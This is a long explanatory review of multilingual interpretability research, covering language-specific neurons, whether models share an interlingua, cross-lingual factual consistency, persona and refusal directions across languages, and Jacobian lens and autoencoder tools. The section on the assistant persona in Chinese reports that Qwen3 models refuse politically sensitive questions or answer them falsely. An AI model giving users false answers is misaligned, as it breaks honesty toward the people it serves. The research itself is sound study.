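The selection method may lower the overlap further. In the second selection, every language was in Latin letters, so a neuron that responded equally to Hindi in both scripts could still miss the cut-off because its activity in the other languages had changed. More importantly, the measure excludes neurons that are active in most languages, so a neuron that represented rain in Hindi, English and Russian, in any script, would appear in neither selection.

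Counting all active features gives a different result. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cites a sparse-autoencoder analysis by Karne in which the same sentence in different scripts activated substantially overlapping features. The two results are compatible if scripts share most features and differ mainly in the language-selective ones. Serbian is a better test than converted Hindi because people use its Latin and Cyrillic scripts about equally often (*One Language, Two Scripts*, 2026), so a model should have learned both.

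Verma and colleagues also tested whether the units affect what a model writes. They replaced the values of selected neurons with those neurons' averages for English text while the models processed Hindi. The table shows the resulting perplexity divided by the original, so a ratio above 1 means worse prediction.

| | Neurons selected only in Devanagari | Neurons selected in both scripts |
|---|---|---|
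| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 2.23 |

In the smaller Llama, perplexity fell because the model often switched to English, which it predicts more easily. Verma and colleagues attribute the rise in the larger Llama to switches into other languages, such as Bengali. Whether perplexity rises or falls is therefore a poor measure of the damage, but in both Llama models the neurons tied to Devanagari had far more effect than those shared by both scripts. In Gemma, the shared neurons also mattered.

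Switching off the neurons that remained after word shuffling also harmed the models. In Llama-3-8B, Hindi perplexity rose more than fourfold. The smaller Llama and Gemma both began mixing Devanagari and Latin letters within single words, much as Llama-2 did when spelling Everest.

The paper's appendix states that script-related neurons matter most for generation, which fits these results better than the main text's explanation. The main text attributes the results to units that stay stable when the surface form changes, but shuffling leaves the script unchanged, and the Llama neurons that were stable across scripts had little effect.

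Neurons selected in both scripts carried more information about a language's family, grammar and sounds than neurons tied to one script, as measured by how well simple regressions on their activity predicted these properties. But such regressions can find accidental patterns when fitted to so few languages.

### Editing the neurons to improve transfer

If these neurons limited what a model could do in a weaker language, adjusting them should help. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. During the tests, they set the target language's neurons to their average value for that language, to zero or to other typical values. The table shows the results for Llama with neurons selected by entropy. The scores are accuracy for XNLI,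 the inference task from the multilingual BERT experiments, and overlap with the correct answer for XQuAD, a question-answering task.

| | XNLI Vietnamese | XNLI Hindi | XNLI Urdu | XQuAD Vietnamese | XQuAD Hindi | XQuAD Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 77.5 |
| Language's average | 79.5 | 75.2 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| Zero | 79.8 | 74.4 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 49.9 | 63.2 |

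Overwriting the language neurons didn't help consistently, whatever the replacement. Training only these neurons on the English task didn't help either, and training random neurons worked equally well. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the language neurons also carry information about the task, and that overwriting them destroys it.

They also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm to task performance, which is true for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where the Hindi and Chinese scores fell by about 14 points. XNLI only requires choosing among three labels, while XQuAD requires an answer in the target language, so the difference may mean that these neurons matter more for writing a language than for reading it.

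Other attempts have had mixed results:

- *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) tested 18 languages. Amplifying a language's neurons steered the output towards nearly all of them and sometimes improved results in that language, but it generally made results in other languages worse.
- Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, trained only the weights of a language's neurons, at most 1% of the model. In 12 languages with little or moderate data, this worked better than training the whole model or a random subset.
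- *Neural FOXP2* (2026) steered language neurons in Llama-3-8B and reports better Hindi and Spanish on four kinds of task, including translation and question answering.
- *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) blended new values with the old ones instead of overwriting them, and transfer improved. It found that transfer worked best when the languages' clusters stayed separate.

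These results contradict the null result less directly than they may seem to, because Gurgurov and colleagues taught the models more of a language, whereas Mondal and colleagues tried to carry over a skill learned in English. The blending result comes closest to a counterexample and suggests that the method of intervention matters.

How neurons are selected may also matter, because a neuron can be active mainly in French without being necessary for French. *CRANE* (2026) selects neurons by how much damage masking them causes, and scores a selection highly if the damage is large in the target language and small in others. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that neurons selected by entropy score close to zero on this measure.

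### A shared core or an incomplete interlingua

Tang and colleagues explain the layer pattern by proposing that early layers convert each language into a shared form, middle layers process it, and late layers convert the result into the output language. In Llama-2, the similarity between translations rose quickly in the first layers, peaked and then fell, while the number of language-specific neurons followed roughly the opposite pattern. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) adds that one group of neurons moves states into a shared space and another moves them out. Most neurons in the second group are language-specific, unlike most in the first. This is consistent with Harrasse and colleagues' small models, in which late features switch the output language.

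This picture is based on where neurons are active, which doesn't fully show what the middle layers contain. A middle layer can have few language-specific neurons and still carry plenty of language-specific information, because what a neuron adds to the residual stream in layer 2 can still be there in layer 30. Deng and colleagues found language features in the middle of the network, and probes can identify the input language at every layer, even from directions that some similarity measures discard.

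The small number of English neurons is also some evidence against a neutral shared form, since English should then need about as much conversion as French. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the training data, which would be consistent with a core that is closer to English. But English names and phrases also appear in other languages' Wikipedia articles, which would raise the entropy of English neurons and keep some of them out of the selection.

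Verma and colleagues argue instead that language-specific units show there is no complete interlingua. Basirat's study of 21 languages offers some support. In BLOOM and another small decoder-only model, a token's language and part of speech became easier to predict together from its state in deeper layers. This could mean that each language has its own representation of nouns and verbs, but the result would be the same if the state held part of speech in one coordinate, shared by all languages, and language in another.

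Most of the evidence fits both views. A network needs language-specific neurons at both ends, and some record of which language to write, whether or not it has a complete shared core. A few findings rule out the extreme versions. The middle layers have language features, so it cannot be true that the core contains no trace of language. Concept swaps worked best with averages over several languages, which rules out a separate system for each language.

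*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* comes closest to measuring how much understanding depends on these neurons. It replaced the activations of a language's neurons with their averages from other languages, then tested reading comprehension with four possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B had scored 47%, or 22 points above chance, and lost about a fifth of that margin in the target language. Scores in other languages fell by at most 2.4 points. Most of the model's comprehension survived, which favours a large shared core, although the method may have missed some of the relevant neurons. The loss is harder to interpret, because damage to the early layers would garble the text before it reached the core, even if the core was complete.

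Perplexity can't settle this either, because it combines errors of wording and meaning. A Hindi unit in a middle layer might only record that the output should be in Devanagari, or it might encode the difference between the three Hindi words for "you", which express different degrees of respect. Removing the unit would raise perplexity in both cases, but the shared code would be incomplete only in the second.

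## Facts, reasoning and persona that differ between languages

Most swap experiments change one word or one grammatical property at a time, so they can't show whether the shared space holds all the content a model uses. Comparing a model's behaviour across languages tests much more of that content at once. If the shared space held all of it, the model's factual answers, conclusions and persona would be the same in every language.

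The multilingual models that researchers have tested differ between languages in the facts they give, their reasoning and their persona. This alone doesn't refute the claim that their internal code is fully shared across languages, because the differences may arise before or after the shared layers, for example if the model misreads the question.

### One question, different answers

The organisation Kreeda Bharti has a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation was founded. The model gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi but often a wrong one in Hebrew. Such gaps are common. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found them even in models whose training data included all the languages in the test. Models almost never answered the difficult questions in *Knowledge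 Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) correctly in every language.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, looked for a cause in the models' internal states. They gave three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5 the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. To measure consistency between two languages, they ranked the answer options by probability in each and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings. They also measured positive transfer from language A to language B,

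transfer(A, B) = |F_A ∩ F_B| / |F_A|,

where F_A is the set of questions that the model answers correctly in A. These are the averages for the smallest Qwen model:

| Task | Languages | Accuracy | Positive transfer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 122 | 51.7% | 59.9% | 0.28 |
| Exam-style questions | 15 | 47.8% | 66.2% | 0.42 |
| Everyday inference | 10 | 52.9% | 66.3% | 0.42 |

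If success in one language were independent of success in another, average transfer would equal average accuracy. Average transfer was only 8 to 18 points higher, and some of that difference must come from easy questions, which two unconnected systems would both get right.

Next, Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer options in the question's language with that of their English translations. They checked whether the model was less consistent in languages where its states leaned further from English. The table shows the correlations for Qwen, where a negative number means that the model was less consistent in those languages.

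| | Reading comprehension | Exam-style questions | Everyday inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 7 billion | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 32 billion | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that models answer inconsistently because they work in subspaces of individual languages instead of a shared one. But on the reading test, which covers by far the most languages, this link disappears in the largest model. Gemma's results were also irregular. For everyday inference, the correlations were −1.0, 0.0 and −0.9 from the smallest model to the largest.

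An intervention gives better evidence. The team computed a steering vector towards English from 50 questions and their translations, then added it at the last token of new prompts. This raised the smallest Gemma model's accuracy and its agreement with the English answers, while subtracting the vector lowered both. English-like states therefore seem to help small models answer correctly. The vector helped larger models much less, and in the largest Qwen model it could increase agreement with the English answers while lowering accuracy.

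### Missing knowledge or noisy recall

When a model gives the wrong year in Hebrew, it may be unable to retrieve the fact from a Hebrew question, or it may retrieve the fact with less confidence. Piratla and colleagues described the difference with a simple formula. Let z be a list of scores for the possible answers. The model draws its answer from the probabilities

softmax(αz),

and a smaller α spreads them more evenly. If Hebrew has the same z as Hindi but a smaller α, 1992 is still the most likely answer, although the model gives it less often. If Hebrew has a different z, another year may be the most likely.

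Asking the question many times can distinguish the two. Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1992, in 40% of its Hebrew attempts and each of six other years in 10%. A single answer is usually wrong, but the most common of many answers will almost always be 1992. If the model gave 1975 in 40% of its attempts instead, the most common answer would almost always be that wrong year.

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining more of these answers brought the results in different languages closer together and raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. They estimate that noise explains the differences for about 90% of questions based on single-language Wikipedia articles and about 95% of exam questions that mixed languages.

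The 90% figure may be too high. To compare free-text answers, the team converted them into vectors and checked whether the average vectors for two languages were about as close as correct answers usually are. Vectors for two different years may be nearly that close. The Kreeda Bharti question also shows that an average can be right when the model's preferred answer is wrong. Gemini's sampled answers averaged 1991.7, but when the researchers turned off random sampling, it answered 1986 every time. They attribute the 1986 answers to a bias that the changed setting introduced.

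Other evidence confirms that recall is noisier in some languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* found significantly more variation between repeated runs in languages with less training data. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 answers per fact from four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and found that the distribution of answers varied with the language. That result fits both explanations, because one distribution can be flatter than another even if the most common answer is the same.

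If noise is the main cause, the facts may well be in a shared store that some languages access less reliably. This would fit the interlingua hypothesis much better than a separate store for each language. The shared code would still be incomplete in the strict sense, because a model's confidence affects what it writes and is therefore part of what the model uses, and here that confidence depends on the language.

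Training can reduce the differences. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, used reinforcement learning to reward two 7-billion-parameter models for answering factual questions consistently across 12 languages. Their analysis suggests that the models' internal processing also became less specialised by language.

### Whether larger models share more

Lim and colleagues found that larger models lean more towards the language of the prompt. In the middle layers of the two smaller Gemma models, the lens favoured English, but in the 27-billion-parameter model it favoured the question's language from layer 22 on. A two-dimensional map of the states showed a similar pattern. Most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38 in the 9-billion-parameter model, while in the 27-billion-parameter model they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters.

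Lindsey and colleagues, however, reported that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

Both results could be correct because they measure different things. Lindsey and colleagues counted the features that were active anywhere in a text, while the lens shows which language's words a state makes most likely just before the answer. In the earlier flower example, changing only the language coordinate switched the lens's top word from English to Chinese. A larger model could share more concepts across languages and still mark the output language more strongly, or start preparing its output earlier.

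The prompt format may also contribute. Lim and colleagues listed the answer options in the question's language, so a larger model may favour those words partly because it is better at repeating text it has just read. Their own explanation is that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in several languages. If so, a larger model would share less of its content across languages, and the two results would conflict. Repeating the fact-deletion test on models of several sizes would help decide between these explanations.

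Studies of behaviour mostly find that size helps, within limits:

- In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models transferred knowledge between languages better in every model family, but the gains shrank as the models grew.
- *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps another. Larger models benefited modestly more when two languages helped each other, and suffered much less when they interfered.
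- *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* found that larger models were more accurate, yet several with more than 20 billion parameters still answered unevenly across languages.

Internal measurements are less uniform. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the circuits that models use to make verbs agree with their subjects. In some model families, these circuits were more similar across languages in larger models, while in others the similarity levelled off or barely changed with size. The amount of training also matters. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared copies of BLOOM trained on 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. The two copies performed about equally well on a grammar task, but the later one shared significantly more features between languages, especially languages written in Latin script. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages only detected punctuation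 and brackets.

On balance, larger models do seem to carry more knowledge from one language to another. It doesn't follow that their states look more alike.

### Answers that form before the reasoning ends

A model could store its facts in one place and still reason separately in each language. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models built on Qwen 2.5 that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and made them reason in the language of the problem. They then cut off the written reasoning at different points and asked for an immediate answer.

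A correct answer after a cut suggests that the model had already worked it out internally, unless the visible text already contained it. Let r be the fraction of the reasoning that the model can see, a(r) the fraction of problems it solves, and g(r) the fraction of those solutions whose answer already appears in the visible text. The score for hidden reasoning is

∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr.

If a model solves 80% of problems after seeing half the reasoning, and the answer is already visible in a quarter of these, that point contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. These are the scores for five of the languages:

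| Model size | English | Chinese | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 32 billion | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With no written reasoning, the largest model solved about a fifth of the problems on its first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Hidden reasoning was much weaker in Telugu and Swahili, but the gap narrowed in larger models, with the Swahili score rising from about a fifth of the English score to more than half. Lim and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 models, so this result supports the idea that a larger model can lean more towards the prompt's language and still treat languages more equally. The comparison is only suggestive because the models in the two studies had different further training.

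Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that the largest model had solved without written reasoning and changed one number in each. The model still gave the old answer in 32% of the English cases and 37% of the Swahili ones, although the old answer remained correct for about a tenth of the edited problems. When they reworded the problems without changing any numbers, the model solved 81% in English and 83% in Swahili. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results.

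To see whether a model reaches the answer in the same way in different languages, the team used the logit lens to track the answer's rank across layers. The lens is easier to interpret here than with words, because the answer is the same numeral in every language. Within each model, the curves looked very similar across languages. Separate circuits in the same layers would also produce similar curves, so this is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it seems.

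The states for languages with plentiful data were also closer to those for English. German states were almost as close when the model got a problem wrong as when it got it right, so a shared correct answer can't explain the similarity. Thai states were closer to English when the model answered correctly, while Swahili states were further away whether it was right or wrong.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model follows a common, English-centred route, but less closely in languages with little data. The low scores could also arise because the model understands the problem poorly, or because its written reasoning is less useful to begin with. On much harder competition problems, no model scored above 0.06 in any language, so there was little hidden reasoning to compare, though stronger models may do more.

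### The assistant's character in 31 languages

Developers train chatbots to behave as helpful assistants, and this character also has a direction in activation space. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026) measured it in Qwen3-32B. In each of 31 languages, the researchers collected the model's ordinary answers to 50 questions and its answers while it played 30 roles, such as an alien or a prisoner. The assistant direction is

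d = (average state in ordinary answers) − (average state in role-played answers).

The cosine between a language's direction and the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so random error explains little of the low Swahili cosine. The standard correction for this error divides the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two same-language cosines, which gives 0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886), or about 0.41.

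The square of the cosine gives the share of a direction that lies along the English one, which is 83% for Spanish but only 14% for Swahili. The directions still have something in common. In 26 of the 31 languages, the vocabulary token whose direction matched best was "recommendations" or "policies".

Similarity to English rose with a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web (Spearman's correlation 0.774). The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). Having a vocabulary similar to that of English did not explain the trend. The tokenizer explained part of it, because it splits text in less common languages into more pieces, but a language's share of Common Crawl still predicted similarity after the researchers controlled for this.

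A harder problem is that, in the role-playing task, the model fully adopted the role in 82% of its answers in languages with plentiful data but in only 38% in those with the least. The researchers used only the successful answers, then repeated the analysis with every answer and found the same correlation. But in some languages the successful answers are a small selection, and the full set includes many that aren't really role-play. The directions may therefore differ partly because the model wrote different kinds of text.

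Chinese is an exception to this pattern. Despite its plentiful training text, its direction had a cosine of only 0.62 with English. Its average cosine with the other 29 languages was 0.51, while those languages averaged 0.79 with each other. Its direction was also the longest, so ordinary and role-played answers were furthest apart in Chinese. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and the researchers suggest that the model's character in Chinese is partly one of following rules, since Qwen3 models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, training gave the model a partly different character in Chinese, and a lack of data did not cause the difference.

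### Refusal directions are more alike

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement between languages for refusal. Using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, they subtracted the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones in each of 14 languages. The resulting directions were approximately parallel across languages.

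Part of the contrast comes from the choice of languages. Most of the 14 have plentiful data, and Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to languages with very little. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found a refusal direction close to the English one for Belarusian but not for Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba.

The methods also differ. Wang and colleagues measured states at the markers that follow the user's request, which are the same tokens in every language. The persona study averaged over whole answers, so its states also reflect the words of each language. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful requests that the model showed no tendency to refuse, leaving the cases where refusal worked best. Refusing is also a narrower behaviour than being an assistant, so it may depend less on the language.

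Even when two groups of states differ in parallel directions across languages, they can be closer together or more spread out in some languages, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish. Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1, harmful and harmless requests scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. The difference was much smaller in Gemma 2, which scored 0.31 in English and 0.28 to 0.29 in the other three languages. So a model may share a direction for refusal across languages but have less information about whether a particular Thai request calls for refusal.

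### Translated prompts, thin data and real differences

Poor translation could create some of these differences. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the persona prompts and Google Translate translated the refusal prompts, and no native speakers checked the persona translations. Machine translation is often worse for languages with little data, so it could produce the same correlation with resources. But bad translation can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps also appeared on the reading-comprehension questions and school mathematics problems, which human translators prepared.

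A shortage of training data in a language is a more general explanation. It would make a model less certain of facts, worse at following a problem and less consistent in its persona. This explanation is hard to test because the developers of most of these models have not published how much text they used in each language. Common Crawl is only a proxy, and probably a poor one for a Chinese company's model. Training otherwise identical models with different amounts of Swahili would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of data.

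Some differences may instead reflect what people write in each language. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and Cucerzan (2026) gave eight models passages from different language editions of Wikipedia. When only one edition contained a fact, the models generally used it, whatever the language of the question. When the editions contradicted each other, the models tended to follow the one in the question's language. The models could evidently read both editions, so the question's language affected which one they relied on.

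The values Claude expresses also vary by language. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's answers showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Poor translation of prompts can't explain the result, because these were users' own conversations. But the people using each language may still differ in ways the controls missed. Anthropic doesn't know the cause but suggests three possibilities: uneven amounts of data, differences in the kinds of text, and conversational norms.

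However, models don't simply reproduce the views of each language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's moral judgments with large international surveys. The judgments varied by language but did not preserve the differences the surveys found between countries.

Even a model with a complete shared code could appropriately give different answers in different languages. If someone asks in Japanese when the school year starts, without naming a country, April is a better answer than September. The model could represent both facts in the shared space and use the question's language to infer what the person wants to know. Differences in values and persona are therefore weaker evidence against a complete shared code than different answers to a question with one correct answer, such as what year Kreeda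 Bharti was founded.

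## Tools that turn internal states into text

To read a shared code, people need a tool that turns its numbers into words. Anthropic published two methods for this in 2026. The Jacobian lens returns a ranked list of words for an internal state, while a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs about it. Researchers have mostly tested both on English prompts, but a few tests involve other languages.

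### From the middle of the network to the end

The logit lens ignores the layers after the one it reads, which makes it unreliable early in the network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured the average effect of those later layers and corrected for it.

The correction uses the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of a tiny change in the j-th number of the intermediate state. Through attention, a change at position t can also affect the final state at any later position t′. The team averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens, and over all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t:

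J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

The lens multiplies a state by this matrix before the usual last steps:

p(ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))).

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the formula for the logit lens.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. A middle layer stores the concept of a flower in the first, but the unembedding row for "flower" uses only the second. A later layer adds twice the first coordinate to the second. For the state (3, 0), the logit lens gives "flower" a score of 0. The Jacobian includes the later layer's addition, so the Jacobian lens gives "flower" a score of 6. In a real model, a later layer might make this addition in some contexts and not in others. Averaging the Jacobian over many texts keeps the words that a state generally makes more likely, either immediately or later on.

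A word can rank highly in the Jacobian lens even if the model never writes it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returned "spider" in intermediate layers. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output, tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question with Mars as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens returned "red" from the early layers onward, while the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red".

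Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate word in advance. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions but substantial for multilingual prompts. In roughly the first third of the network, its lists were mostly noise too. The team can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens misses what is there.

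### A small part of the state

To measure how much of a state the lens captures, the researchers approximated states as positively weighted sums of the lens's token directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. They call the set of these sums the J-space. A state's best approximation in the J-space, its word-like part, never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

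To test whether this small part matters, the team recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. A sum of 16 token directions accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance in the resulting vector. The team then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another item, such as soccer with rugby, using changes of equal size.

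| What the researchers swapped | Target among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% |
| Word-like part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also held the relevant token directions at their original values, the rest of the vector had no effect at all.

This difference is partly built in, because the lens finds directions that make the model more likely to produce a word, and the test requires it to produce one. Questions with an unspoken step are a fairer test. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 legs to 6, although it wrote neither animal's name. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the word-like part of the intermediate concept produced the intended answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept did so 28% of the time, and 6% when the word-like part was held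 fixed.

But some behaviour doesn't depend on the word-like part. The researchers gave the model passages in a language such as Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must also represent the language in another form, which it uses for writing and which the swap doesn't change.

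The team also removed the ten strongest token directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed, but translation quality fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This fits the idea that translation passes through concepts the model can also name. However, summarising and sonnet writing also suffered, so the removal may impair writing in general.

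Much of what the lens can't turn into words seems to be bookkeeping. When the researchers applied it to features from a sparse autoencoder, most features didn't correspond to any small set of words. One marked the first digit of a page range in a citation, which people could describe in a sentence but not in a single word.

### English words for a Chinese answer

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小, "small". In intermediate layers, the lens returned "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the correct answer, 大. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, "long". They suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English and separately represents the language it should answer in.

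*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worried that the Chinese result might be spurious. The directions for "big" and 大 are probably similar and differ mainly in a component for the language. English tokens may also have slightly longer vectors, which would put them at the top of the list more often.

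A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose the lens assigns these directions:

| | Size | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 大 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "long" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 长 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The swap calculates how much of each English direction a state contains and exchanges the two amounts. The English directions have the same third coordinate, so the exchange only switches the first two. A thoroughly Chinese state for "big", (2, 0, −1), becomes the equivalent state for "long", (0, 2, −1). In this example, swapping the English directions works whatever language the state is in. The experiment is therefore good evidence that "big" and 大 share a direction but weak evidence that the direction is English. Nanda still judged that the results as a whole suggest the model uses English by default, and he expected Chinese models to use a mixture of Chinese and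 English.

Other readings from the lens include more non-English words. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the input and output weights of features in a transcoder. For one feature, the lens decoded the input weights as "water", *água*, *eau* and *aigua*, together with common French words such as *avec*, and the output weights as *eau*. Two other features showed the same pattern for love and games, with output weights decoded as the first letters of *amour* and *jeu*. Each of the three appears to combine a concept that many languages share with a signal that the text is French. These examples are hand-picked, but they show in the weights the same separation of concept and language that the concept swaps suggested.

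### A second model and a larger Chinese vocabulary

Nanda and two students built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 text samples. They reproduced the multilingual results, both when reading states and when swapping words. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of setup mistakes or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. If the directions for France and Paris are similar, replacing France could change the answer by replacing part of Paris, without the model reasoning from one to the other. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for that model.

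Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often returned 什么意思, "what meaning", or 这句话, "this sentence". In one case, this happened at the line break after a line of verse that had looked like prose, and "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. Pushing the model's states away from these tokens made it miss more puns. Nanda suspects that English-language models contain similar states, which the lens can't show because their vocabularies have no single token for them. The finding is preliminary, with only two prompts for each kind of task. If it is confirmed, a Chinese vocabulary can reveal something that an English one misses, even when both are used to read the same kind of state.

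### Concepts longer than one token

The lens returns only a fragment of some words, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". This limitation should matter most in languages whose words the tokenizer usually splits into several pieces.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages for each of about 12,700 common words, stopping just before the word would appear. They averaged the model's states at the end of these passages to get μ_w for word w, and computed the direction

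t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages and λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. Subtracting μ removes what all the contexts have in common, and the inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions that vary a great deal anyway. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Like the tuned lens, however, it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and returned the answer.

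The oracle lens uses two additional models, trained to find short phrases whose templates add up to a given internal state. When Claude Haiku 4.5 processed a program with a bug, the lens returned "delete keys while iterating", a fair description of the mistake. On average, the lens's phrases explained 31% of the variance after rescaling.

Even with longer phrases, the result is a list with no grammar connecting its items. "Peter", "John" and "kill" could mean that Peter killed John or that John killed Peter, whereas a UNL graph would record which. The number of words can also overstate the number of ideas. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache pointed out that the 25 or so directions active at once may be several aspects of a single idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two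 in any single layer.

### Describing a state and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder writes prose instead of a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a state in place of one token's vector, inside a prompt that asks for an explanation. It writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
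2. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads this text and produces a vector.

If h is the original state, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The team reports the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average state. If states have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15 on average, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0.

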